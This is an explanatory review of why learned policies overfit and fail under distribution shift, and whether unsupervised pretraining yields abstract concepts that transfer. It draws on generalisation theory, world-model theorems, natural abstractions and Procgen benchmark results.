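# Brittleness and overfitting in learned policies, and whether unsupervised pretraining gives concepts that transfer

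## Policies, overfitting and the claim made for pretraining

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In current machine learning, the rule is usually a neural network that takes in, for example, camera images or game screens and outputs motor commands or button presses. Such a network can perform almost perfectly in the situations it was trained on, then fail when someone moves the camera, changes the tablecloth or asks for a different object. One proposed remedy is unsupervised pretraining, a first phase of training that uses neither labels nor task rewards (scores that a designer sets for doing a particular task). In this phase, the network might fill in missing parts of images or text, or try out actions in an environment with no set goal. Proponents hope that it will learn general concepts, such as "object" or "support", and that a policy built on them will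 still work in new environments.

### Three ways to train a policy

A policy is usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Often the policy receives only an observation, such as an image, instead of the full state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward collected over an episode. Suppose a robot arm has to reach for a cube. The designer gives it one point whenever the gripper touches the cube, the arm tries movements, and training makes those that led to points more probable.

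A policy can also be learned from demonstrations. A person steers the arm to the cube a few hundred times while a computer records each camera image with the movement that followed. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, then adjusts the network to maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions given the observed states (*Robotic Assistant*, 2025). This requires no task reward. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, describes that as a practical advantage, since nobody has to design a reward and the robot runs fewer risks by exploring. Imitation is still not strictly unsupervised, because each image is labelled with the action the network should produce.

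The third route is interaction without task rewards. The arm pushes, pokes and moves around, and the training procedure generates its own learning signal. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), the agent pretrains on goals that it sets for itself. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) is part of the work on skill policies, which take an extra input that selects one of many behaviours. Either kind of agent may learn to do many things, but someone still has to connect its behaviours to the cube task.

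### Overfitting and six kinds of shift

A network overfits when it latches on to peculiarities of its training situations that do not recur elsewhere. If the cube always lay a hand's breadth from a coffee stain, the arm may have learned to reach for a point beside the stain. The common measure is the generalisation gap, which Kirk and colleagues define for policies as

Gap(π) = R(π, training situations) − R(π, test situations),

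where R is the expected return over a set of situations. The test is zero-shot: the policy gets no further training in the new situations before it has to act in them.

The gap between training and test performance is misleading on its own. A policy that moves at random has a gap of about zero. Suppose one policy reaches the cube in 95% of trials in the training room and 70% elsewhere, while another reaches it in 40% of trials in both. The first policy is better in both settings, despite its gap of 25 points. A small gap can also mean that the test was easier than the training. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, useful mostly to people who need assurance that a deployed policy will not fall far below its training score. They also point out that much reinforcement learning research, such as work on Atari games, tested policies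 in the same environment they were trained in. The gap is then zero by construction, but these policies often failed when only the random seed that set the starting conditions changed.

A policy can overfit even when its training and test situations come from the same source. In CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, a policy trained on too few levels will do worse on new ones from the same generator. Distribution shift, by contrast, is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it encounters later, and a situation that the training data did not cover is out of distribution. More training data from the same source helps with overfitting but may do nothing for distribution shift.

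Kirk and colleagues sort shifts by the part of the environment that varies: the state, the dynamics (how the world responds to actions), the observation or the reward. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts them by what changes for the robot. A shift is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. One shift can be all three, and the paper lists 22 finer axes under these headings. Together, the two schemes give six kinds of shift for the cube robot.

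| Shift | Example | What the policy has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The cube is green, or the lamp is dimmer | Move exactly as before |
| Layout | A bottle stands in the way, or the table is higher | Take a different path |
| Starting state | The arm begins folded back | Start from a posture absent from training |
| Dynamics | The cube is heavier, or the table is slippery | Use different force, though the first image may look the same |
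| Goal or instruction | "Touch the plate" | Act differently in the same scene |
| New combination | A red cube on the right, when training had red cubes on the left and blue ones on the right | Join two things it learned separately |

Ignoring what changed helps a policy only when the change is in appearance, such as the colour of a cube. A policy that ignored the height of the table would hit the table. New combinations of factors are difficult for a different reason, which Kirk and colleagues trace to the training data. If two factors, such as colour and side, always vary together in training, the policy cannot learn that they can vary separately.

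The available tests cover these shifts unevenly. Of the 55 environments surveyed by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the state, 29 the observation, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. This is largely because it is easier to rearrange or recolour objects than to build an adjustable physics engine. They found only one environment, *CausalWorld* (2020), that made all four easy to test. It is a simulated robot benchmark in which the experimenter can alter the properties of the environment and so separate one kind of generalisation from another.

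### The claim for pretraining

Training on a few situations cannot by itself determine what a policy should do in others. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) calls the problem impossible without sufficient structure and prior information. Pretraining is a way to get prior information from unlabeled data. However, the term refers to three different procedures, and success with one is weak evidence that another will work.

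Some researchers pretrain a network on images or video by hiding part of a picture, or the frames that come next, and training the network to predict what is missing. They keep the encoder, the part of the network that turns raw input into a list of numbers called the representation. The representation contains no behaviour, so a policy has to learn on top of it. During this later training, the encoder is either frozen (left unchanged) or fine-tuned (adjusted along with the policy).

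An agent that explores without rewards learns behaviours, or a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action. By acting, the agent has a chance to learn what happens when a gripper pushes a cube, which it could not learn from any number of still photographs.

Language models are pretrained by showing them the opening of a passage, having them predict the next word or piece of a word, and shifting their parameters slightly so that the actual continuation becomes more probable (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Repeating this over much of the internet produces a model that can write fluently about cubes, though its training involved no physical contact with them. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is meant to add that link to the physical world. It is a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text, and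 it takes camera images and an instruction as input. Gao and colleagues observed that open-source VLAs often struggled when the instruction changed, which is where web text should help most.

Before any of these systems existed, Bengio (2012), in *Deep Learning of Representations for Unsupervised and Transfer Learning*, wanted learned features that are more abstract, each unaffected by most of the variation in the training data, but that together preserve as much of the input's information as possible. For the cube robot, one feature could give the cube's position whatever the lighting and another could give the lighting, so that no information is lost and a policy can use the feature it needs. Bengio required the distribution of the inputs, P(x), to be structurally related to the task, P(y|x), which is to predict an answer y from an input x. He had in mind predictions on examples from a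 different distribution than the training examples.

The claim under test is that a network pretrained without labels or task rewards learns abstract concepts, and that a policy built on them keeps working under shifts that would make a policy trained from scratch fail. One reason to expect this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different learners converge on the same high-level concepts. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) found that pretraining lowered test error on handwritten digits and acted as a regulariser, a constraint that reduces overfitting, but the test digits came from the same distribution as the training digits. According to *Generalizable Features From Unsupervised Learning* (Mirza, Courville and Bengio, 2016), that benefit faded after 2012 as researchers developed better regularisers,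 network designs and ways of setting the initial weights. Transfer to unfamiliar situations remained the more interesting reason to pretrain.

### The block-tower experiment

Mirza and colleagues tested the idea on a small problem, predicting whether a tower of blocks will fall. They used a physics engine to produce videos of towers three, four and five blocks high, with 8,000 training clips and 3,000 test clips for each height, balanced between towers that stood and towers that fell. They trained one network, the frame predictor, to generate the last frame of a clip from the first by minimising the squared error against the real frame, which requires no labels. A variant generated the frames one at a time, using each generated frame as the next input.

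A separate network, the stability judge, learned from labeled examples to predict whether a tower would fall. The baseline judge received only the first frame, while the others also received the predictor's predicted image of the last frame. Each judge was trained on labeled towers of one height and tested on towers of all three heights. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Blocks in labelled training towers | Blocks in test towers | First frame only | With predicted last frame | With frame-by-frame prediction |
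|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 91.9% | 95.5% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 4 | 66.1% | 92.6% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 63.7% | 89.0% | 84.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 52.5% | 80.5% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 87.0% | 92.5% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 5 | 75.5% | 89.1% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 59.3% | 58.3% | 58.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 67.2% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 86.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

For a judge trained on three blocks and tested on five, the generalisation gap shrinks from 28 points to between 6 and 7 with the better predictor. That is a large effect. In the other direction it disappears: judges trained on five blocks and tested on three gain nothing from the predicted frame. Mirza and colleagues suggest that a balanced short tower looks like an unstable tall one. Their taller towers had smaller offsets between blocks, so a judge raised on five blocks would take the wider offsets of a sound three-block tower for a sign of collapse. (Both predictors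 have identical figures in the last two rows of the table, which may be coincidence or a slip in copying.)

These results are weaker evidence that a concept transfers than the numbers first suggest. The judge gets a picture of the predicted outcome but none of the predictor's internal features, and a heap of blocks on the floor looks much the same whether three fell or five. The experiment therefore shows that a prediction can carry over to new towers, but not whether the predictor has an internal representation of stability. The test towers also may not have been new to the predictor. The labels covered one height, but Mirza and colleagues do not report restricting the predictor's videos in the same way, and if it had watched towers of every height, only the judge faced unfamiliar ones. The results also depended heavily on data augmentation, here random flips and changes of contrast and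 brightness in the training images. Without it, the judge with five-block labels and a predicted last frame scored 50% on four-block towers, which is chance level. Finally, the judge only classifies towers and never has to act on its classifications, as a policy would.

### Three requirements for an abstract concept

A contribution to the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) defines an abstract variable, or concept, as a feature that examples share and that, once known, allows generalisation to new ones. For a policy, this definition gives three requirements that experiments can check separately: the network contains the information, the policy uses it, and the policy still works when surface features change.

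Presence is the weakest of these. Experimenters usually look for it with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the cube's position, from the network's internal activity. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields talk about representation, that information can be present in a format that later stages cannot easily process. For example, the retina's output contains the identity of every object in view, but a simple linear readout cannot recover it. A powerful enough probe might therefore find a "concept" that the policy itself cannot use.

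Testing whether a network uses information requires an intervention because, as Baker and colleagues note, a state can be relevant to the goal and easy to decode yet play no causal part in behaviour. For example, the cube's position may be easy to decode from the network while the arm steers by the coffee stain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing for use by removing the information from the internal activity and seeing whether performance on the task drops. It also proposes a stricter test, patching in the information from another input and checking that the network makes the predicted mistake. An arm that uses the cube's position should reach to the right when it receives the internal activity from an image with the cube on the right. Herrmann and Levinstein include use among their criteria for calling something in a language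 model a belief, along with uniformity, which is similar to the remaining requirement.

That requirement is stability when surface features change, and the cleanest measurement of it comes from Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*. They train a linear readout on half of the possible situations and test it on the other half. In their example, a readout trained to tell red berries from blue ones of one shape should work without retraining on berries of another shape. If it does better than chance on the new shape, the representation is at least partly abstract.

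Their own networks show that a code can contain all the information about a variable without a readout of that variable working in new situations. They began with five underlying variables and trained an autoencoder, a network that has to reconstruct its input from an internal code, to scramble them into a code of nearly 200 dimensions without losing information. A linear readout did well on the half of the situations it was trained on and failed on the other half. They then trained a further network, with this code as its input, to perform several classification tasks at once. With only one task, its representation collapsed to a single dimension, but with at least as many tasks as variables, readouts also worked on the untrained half. Training by reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The abstraction came from the variety of tasks, each with its own feedback, rather than from the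 unsupervised step, which was designed to scramble the variables.

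## What theory says a policy needs in order to generalise

Johnston and Fusi's networks developed abstract representations once they had several tasks to learn, but they only had to classify. A policy acts, observes the result and acts again, so it has chances to correct itself that a classifier lacks, but also new ways to fail.

### Acting in an unknown environment

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that reinforcement learning has a problem with generalisation that ordinary classification does not have, even when the new environments come from the same source as the training ones. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. A hand-drawn map marks the otter enclosure, so the robot has all the information it needs. It can read the map, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works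 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the map works better during training, because the robot can learn a small set of maps perfectly. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would work better in new zoos.

Their argument starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task in which the agent sees the whole current state. If the agent sees only part of the state, the task is a partially observed MDP, or POMDP. After training on data D, many different MDPs still agree with everything in D and disagree about situations that D did not cover. Ghosh and colleagues give each candidate M a probability P(M|D). They then define a POMDP in which every episode begins by drawing one M from this distribution, without telling the agent which. They call it the epistemic POMDP, because what the agent cannot see is a gap in its own knowledge, even if the camera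 shows everything. If the prior beliefs are right, a policy's expected return in new situations is

J(π) = average of J_M(π) over M drawn from P(M|D),

which is exactly its return in the epistemic POMDP.

For example, an agent might play a guessing game in which it has to name the piece of clothing in a picture. It keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right, and loses a point for each wrong guess. Suppose the training data leave three possible labels for a new picture: shirt with probability 0.5, coat with 0.3 and dress with 0.2.

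An agent trained in the standard way learns one best action per picture, because in a fully observed MDP some policy of that kind is always optimal. It guesses "shirt". Half the time it is right at once, and the other half it repeats "shirt" forever. An agent that remembers its wrong guesses and eliminates them needs

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 tries on average.

An agent without memory can still avoid the endless loop by guessing at random. If it guesses label i with probability πᵢ, it needs 1/πᵢ tries on average when i is the right answer. Its overall average is therefore the sum of pᵢ/πᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that i is right. This is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ, so the agent should guess shirt 42% of the time, coat 32% and dress 26%. It then needs (√0.5 + √0.3 + √0.2)² ≈ 2.9 tries on average, which is only slightly better than the 3 it would need if it guessed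 all three labels equally often, and much worse than an agent with memory can do.

Ghosh and colleagues ran the game with ten kinds of clothing, 10,000 training pictures and a limit of 20 guesses. A standard algorithm learned to repeat its mistakes. One variant switched to random guesses after a first miss, and another worked by elimination. Both variants did better than the standard algorithm on new pictures, but all three had the same training score, so training scores gave no basis for choosing between them.

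A policy can also be right in almost every possible environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns 1 point in 99% of the environments that fit the data and loses 200 points in the remaining 1%. Always taking it is optimal with 99% probability, yet it loses about one point per step on average. A policy that chooses between this action and doing nothing with equal probability loses half as much. In another of the paper's examples, two actions each earn 1 point in one environment and lose 2 in the other, with both environments equally likely. The best memoryless policy takes neither action, although doing nothing is the wrong choice in both environments. Adding noise to every action doesn't solve the problem in general, because a good policy acts randomly only where it is unsure, and should go straight to the exit in a maze like those it trained on.

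Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalised disagreement between them, and combined them so that an action stays available if any one of them gives it a high probability. This method beat a standard algorithm on unseen levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. An ensemble without the penalty achieved part of the improvement. The researchers call their method a crude approximation to the epistemic POMDP, so the results support the theory only moderately.

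Pretraining could help here by narrowing the possibilities. If better features raised the probability of "shirt" from 0.5 to 0.9, the stubborn agent would get stuck less often, but still one time in ten. Ghosh and colleagues trace the problem to the objective the policy optimises, and say that no choice of representation can fully solve it.

### Why robust agents need world models

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) establishes, for a particular class of tasks, how much an agent has to know about its environment to do well after a shift. In the paper, a causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability distribution of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike correlations alone, such a model predicts what happens when somebody intervenes, for instance by forcing a variable to take some value.

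An agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that does not depend on the others, such as fixing its value or moving an object a set distance. The theorem applies to an agent whose regret stays within a bound δ under all local interventions on the environment's variables and all random mixtures of them. For almost all tasks that meet two assumptions, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The errors in the model's probabilities are zero when δ is zero and grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

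One assumption is that some change in the environment would change the best decision. The other, more restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment. Image classification meets this second assumption, but pushing a cube does not, because each push changes the scene the robot faces next. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such tasks but have not proved that it does. The agent is also told which shift has occurred, which makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must have learned at least as much.

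The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, a robot might choose between betting that a cube is heavy, which earns 1 point if it is right, and passing, which earns a guaranteed half point. An experimenter swaps in a heavy cube in a known fraction of trials and raises that fraction until the robot switches from passing to betting. If an optimal robot switches at one quarter, the chance of a heavy cube at that point is one half, so a third of the untouched cubes must be heavy. With enough such interventions, Richens and Everitt can recover the whole graph, including variables that the agent never observes.

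Sequential tasks are the subject of Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which every state is reachable from every other and the dynamics never change. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in order, such as "reach the door, then press the switch". For every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

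√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent that succeeds half as often as the best one on goals with up to 101 sub-goals must encode that probability to within 0.1. If the same agent handles only goals with two sub-goals, the error bound is 1, which is no constraint. Long goals matter because small mistakes about the dynamics add up over many steps. The method again relies on choices. It gives the agent a goal that can be satisfied in either of two ways, and the agent's first action reveals which way it treats as more likely to succeed. In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the dynamics with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

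They also prove that an agent optimal only for goals one step ahead need not have a world model. Its policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities. So success on short tasks, which many benchmarks measure, is poor evidence of a world model.

Neither theorem implies that pretraining produces such a model, because both assume an agent that already generalises very widely and derive what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. For example, the observed frequencies of symptoms and diseases are usually compatible with causation in either direction, and finding the right direction requires interventions or further assumptions. A network trained only on observations could therefore predict its data perfectly and still fail after an intervention. An agent that explores without rewards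 can intervene, but only on the parts of its environment it can reach.

The results also don't show that a policy learns the abstract concepts that proponents of pretraining hope for. The 2025 theorem establishes that the information is present in the policy, but the paper notes that this does not show that the agent plans with it. A huge table of transition probabilities would satisfy the theorem without containing anything like the concept of support. The theorems do rule out a policy that handles all these goals or shifts without having learned anything about how its environment works.

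### Conditions for pretraining to carry over

Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Ability of Unsupervised Pretraining*, start from the pretraining side. In their setting, a second and usually much smaller model learns a labelled task on top of a pretrained encoder. They call this second phase fine-tuning, but in their main theorem the encoder stays frozen. With probability at least 1 − ν, the error on the labelled task exceeds the lowest achievable error by no more than

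C·(pretraining error)^β + 4G·(complexity) + 4B·√(ln(1/ν)/n) + 4B·(input mismatch) + (task mismatch).

Here n is the number of labelled examples, B is the largest possible loss on one example, and G limits how sharply the loss can change with the model's output.

| Term | What it measures | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining error | How far the encoder and its decoder fall short of the best pair on the pretraining task; C and β set how much of this carries over | More unlabelled data |
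| Complexity | How easily the small model can fit random labels, given the encoder | A simpler model, more labelled data |
| Square root | The luck of the draw in the labelled examples | More labelled data |
| Input mismatch | The distance between the inputs of the two phases, from 0 to 1 | Pretraining on inputs like those of the task |
| Task mismatch | The excess error that remains even with the ideal encoder for the pretraining task | A pretraining task that needs the same information |

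The bound makes precise a common argument for pretraining, that the learning that needs the most data happens where data are plentiful. The complexity term covers only the small model, so a few labelled examples can be enough. Deng and colleagues find β = ½ for pretraining on partly masked images followed by a two-class task, assuming that some network could reconstruct the images perfectly. Cutting the pretraining error a hundredfold then cuts its contribution to the bound only tenfold.

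More unlabelled data from the same source reduces neither kind of mismatch. If a cube takes up only a few pixels, an encoder could reconstruct almost the whole image while discarding the cube, which a policy for touching cubes would need. Deng and colleagues note that masking can add to the input mismatch, because the encoder trains on images with holes and later receives whole ones.

The input-mismatch term is also very coarse. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two phases in the probability of any set of inputs. If all the pretraining photographs show a white tablecloth and all the task photographs show a checked one, the distance is 1, however similar the scenes are otherwise. Since the loss cannot exceed B, the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches ¼. An encoder that ignores tablecloths might transfer perfectly well, but this theorem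 could not be used to prove this.

The theorem has a larger gap when applied to brittle policies, because it assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It allows the distribution to shift between pretraining and the labelled task, but not after training ends. It also doesn't cover policies, whose actions affect which inputs come next.

### Separating the factors without labels

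Researchers call a representation disentangled if it encodes each underlying factor as a separate number, which is close to what Bengio wanted. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot identify these factors without further assumptions. With two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets of variables explain the data equally well but mix all the factors together.

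The simplest case has two factors, the cube's position a and the brightness b. Suppose both are independent and follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent, each following a standard bell curve, and a and b can be calculated from them. A model built on u and v can therefore generate the same images, equally often, as a model built on a and b, so no number of images can distinguish the two models.

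The difference can be serious for a policy. Suppose a policy trains on a representation consisting of u and v, at a single brightness, b = 0. The rule "position = √2·u" is then perfect. When the brightness rises to 1, the same rule gives a position one unit away from the cube's true position. The change would not have affected a policy that received a directly. v contains the information needed to correct the error, but nothing in training required the policy to use it.

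The theorem has limited force for real learners because they always come with assumptions. A network's design favours some solutions. A few labels, or pairs of images that differ in only one factor, add information that unlabelled single images lack. Experiments are needed to show whether these assumptions suit the world and how much disentanglement helps a policy.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has proposed a reason why the assumptions might suit the world. He described his natural abstraction hypothesis in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The hypothesis is that different learners converge on the same concepts, that these are mostly the concepts people use, and that they consist of the information about a thing that remains relevant far away from it.

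Wentworth's usual example is a tree. The exact positions of its molecules have no detectable effect on anything across a field, because noise in the air between wipes out the signal, but its height and species do have an effect. A learner that could simulate every molecule would not need the concept "tree", but a learner with limited capacity has to summarise, and it does best to keep the information that affects things far away. Part of this argument is supported by a mathematical result that Wentworth calls the telephone theorem: where things interact only with their neighbours, the only information that survives over long distances is information that each step passes on essentially perfectly.

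In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth applied the idea to human values. A system that predicts the world well must predict people, so information about what they care about must be somewhere inside it. It is harder to say whether that information has a simple embedding, such as a single direction in the network's internal activity, that later training could pick out. Networks do have simple embeddings of trees, and Wentworth argued that people have values much as trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would have a simple embedding of human values. He later said the 70% was for a narrower claim, that the hypothesis holds and the things people care about are natural abstractions. He raised that estimate to at least 85% but was less sure about values themselves.

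Even if pretraining produces a concept, later training may not use it. Wentworth imagined a second learner that has access to the pretrained model and receives imperfect data about what people want. It might score well by using the model's concept of human values, or it might learn the quirks of how people collected the data. The data would have to be good enough to point to the concept but too noisy to reveal the quirks, and he allowed that no data may meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working if pretraining had produced the concept, and the whole path about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These are one person's judgements, not measurements, but Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, was far more confident that pretraining would yield the concept than that further training would attach behaviour to it.

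Wentworth acknowledged on AXRP that his theorems describe information in the world and do not yet establish which learners will converge on it. Optimal performance does not guarantee convergence, since a system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, with only noise visible in between. He expects learners to converge because training favours solutions that survive small changes to the network or the data. A less exotic possibility than encryption is a fractured representation, in which a network handles one concept with several unrelated pieces. As evidence for the hypothesis, Wentworth cites children, who learn the word "apple" from one or two examples despite the astronomical number of ways to sort images into apples and everything else. This suggests that children have strong expectations about what counts as a concept, but a network may not share them.

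Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, has worked on a difficulty that would remain even if the hypothesis were true, which he calls concept extrapolation. A concept learned from past data can be extended to new situations in several ways that fit the past data equally well. Suppose every smiling face in a training set has the word "happy" printed on it and every frowning face has the word "sad". A classifier that relies on the word and one that relies on the mouth will give the same label to every training image. They will give different labels to a smiling face with the word "sad" on it, and the training labels don't determine which is right.

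Natural abstractions reduce the number of candidates, but they do not determine which one was intended here, since smiles and printed words are both natural concepts and pretraining may well give a network both. Armstrong's approach is to have the system find the competing extensions, then act cautiously or ask a person which one they meant. In Ghosh and colleagues' terms, each extension corresponds to an environment consistent with the data, and a policy that commits to one of them is like the agent that keeps guessing "shirt".

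### Which premises experiments can test

Some of these premises are easy to test. Researchers can probe the epistemic POMDP by varying the number of training levels and comparing policies with and without memory. They can also keep a task fixed while changing the pretraining data, even though they cannot reliably measure the total variation distance between two large collections of images. The most direct experiment, based on concept extrapolation, is to train a policy where two concepts always coincide, then separate them and see which one the policy follows.

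One bad failure shows that a policy lacks the robustness the world-model theorems assume, but passing a hundred tests does not show that a policy has it, because no experimenter can try every intervention or every long sequence of goals. Disentangling factors without assumptions is provably impossible, so experiments can only test whether particular networks and data supply assumptions that work.

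Researchers can test whether networks converge on natural abstractions for concepts that people can label. They can train networks of different designs on different data, then check whether each network has a concept such as "tree" or "cube", whether it uses the concept, and whether the concept is stable. This is harder to do for human values, because Wentworth himself wrote in 2020 that nobody knew what type of mathematical object to look for, and that researchers might not recognise the embedding if they found it.

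## Experiments on unseen game levels

Video games are convenient for measuring overfitting because a program called a level generator can produce as many levels as an experimenter needs. The generator builds each level from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. The experimenter trains a policy on levels from some seeds and tests it, without further training, on levels from others. Both sets of levels come from the same generator, so a drop in score reflects overfitting rather than distribution shift.

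### CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced CoinRun for this purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In each level, a character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The only reward is for reaching the coin. They trained policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one policy on an unlimited supply, about two million of which came up during training. Each policy trained for 256 million steps. They compared a small network, common in work on Atari games, with a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions.

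| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks fail on a third of the new levels. With 4,000, the deeper network's score on new levels is within two points of its training score, while the small network still has a gap of 12 points. The small network's gap nearly closes with more training levels. It shrinks by 26 points between 500 and 16,000 levels, but about a third of that comes from the network getting worse at its training levels.

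The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game, Cobbe and colleagues found a gap of 12 points at 16,000 levels, and it fell below one point only at 64,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, the training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. This is unusual, since more training data normally makes the training set harder to fit. The researchers suggest that a varied set includes easy levels, which teach skills the policy needs for the hard ones.

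The researchers also tried standard regularisers on 500 levels of CoinRun. Penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network during training, covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles and rescaling the network's internal signals all improved scores on unseen levels. Combining three of these was only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they address similar causes. Making the actions more random, either by replacing some with random ones or by rewarding the policy for staying unpredictable, helped more, though these policies also trained for twice as long as most of the others.

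One game is a narrow basis for conclusions about reinforcement learning, so *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games. In almost all of them, policies overfitted small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and unseen ones. Larger networks did better on unseen levels. Because training on many set sizes takes a lot of compute, the paper recommended a standard test with 500 training levels in hard mode or 200 in easy mode. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the easy-mode test, training policies on the first 200 levels and testing them on all later ones.

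In another Procgen experiment, every episode began at the same first level, and completing a level moved the policy to the next one in a fixed sequence, roughly as in Atari games. In most games the policies became competent at the first several levels. But when Cobbe and colleagues then chose the levels at random, they found that the policies had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

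### What a gap measures

A generalisation gap is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score from random play. Suppose a policy scores 9 on its training levels and 6 on unseen ones, a gap of 3, while a policy that presses buttons at random scores 3 on both. The trained policy keeps 67% of its raw score on unseen levels, but its gain over random play falls from 6 to 3, so it keeps only 50% of that gain. If random play scored 5.5 on both, the gap would still be 3, but the policy would keep only 14% of its gain.

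Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes measuring a random policy on both sets of levels and reporting its scores next to the trained policy's. The share of the gain that survives is then

(test score − random score on test levels) / (training score − random score on training levels).

Keshari trained policies on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 others. Four of the games show how much the baseline can matter. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

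| Game and training steps | Training levels | Unseen levels | Random play, training / unseen | Raw score kept | Gain over random kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 25 million | 29.98 | 27.87 | 1.40 / 1.67 | 93% | 92% |
| CoinRun, 8 million | 5.74 | 5.72 | 2.94 / 3.28 | 100% | 87% |
| Miner, 8 million | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.24 / 1.17 | 79% | 76% |
| Heist, 25 million | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.54 / 3.15 | 43% | None |

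In Heist, where the player collects keys to open locks, the trained policy does no better than random play on unseen levels, even though it keeps almost half its training score. Everything it measurably learned was therefore specific to the training levels. Its training score rose from 4.42 at 8 million steps to 6.94 at 25 million with no measurable gain on unseen levels, although the longer runs also used a different training configuration. In CoinRun, the trained policy scored the same on training and unseen levels. This might hide a small loss, because the random policy scored slightly higher on the unseen levels, but that difference is within the noise.

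The score also depends on how the experimenter turns the policy's output into actions. A Procgen policy assigns a probability to each of 15 actions. The experimenter can sample an action from these probabilities or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy selection. In Miner, sampling from Keshari's policies gave a score of 5.93 on unseen levels. Greedy selection from the same networks gave 0.60, about half the score of random play. The gap between training and unseen levels was still smaller with greedy selection, 0.61 against 1.55, so judging by the gap alone would favor greedy selection despite its much lower score.

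A greedy policy may get stuck repeating a failed move, like the agent that keeps guessing "shirt" in the epistemic POMDP. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, though, greedy selection scored higher than sampling (25.79 against 22.89), so no fixed correction converts between greedy and sampled scores.

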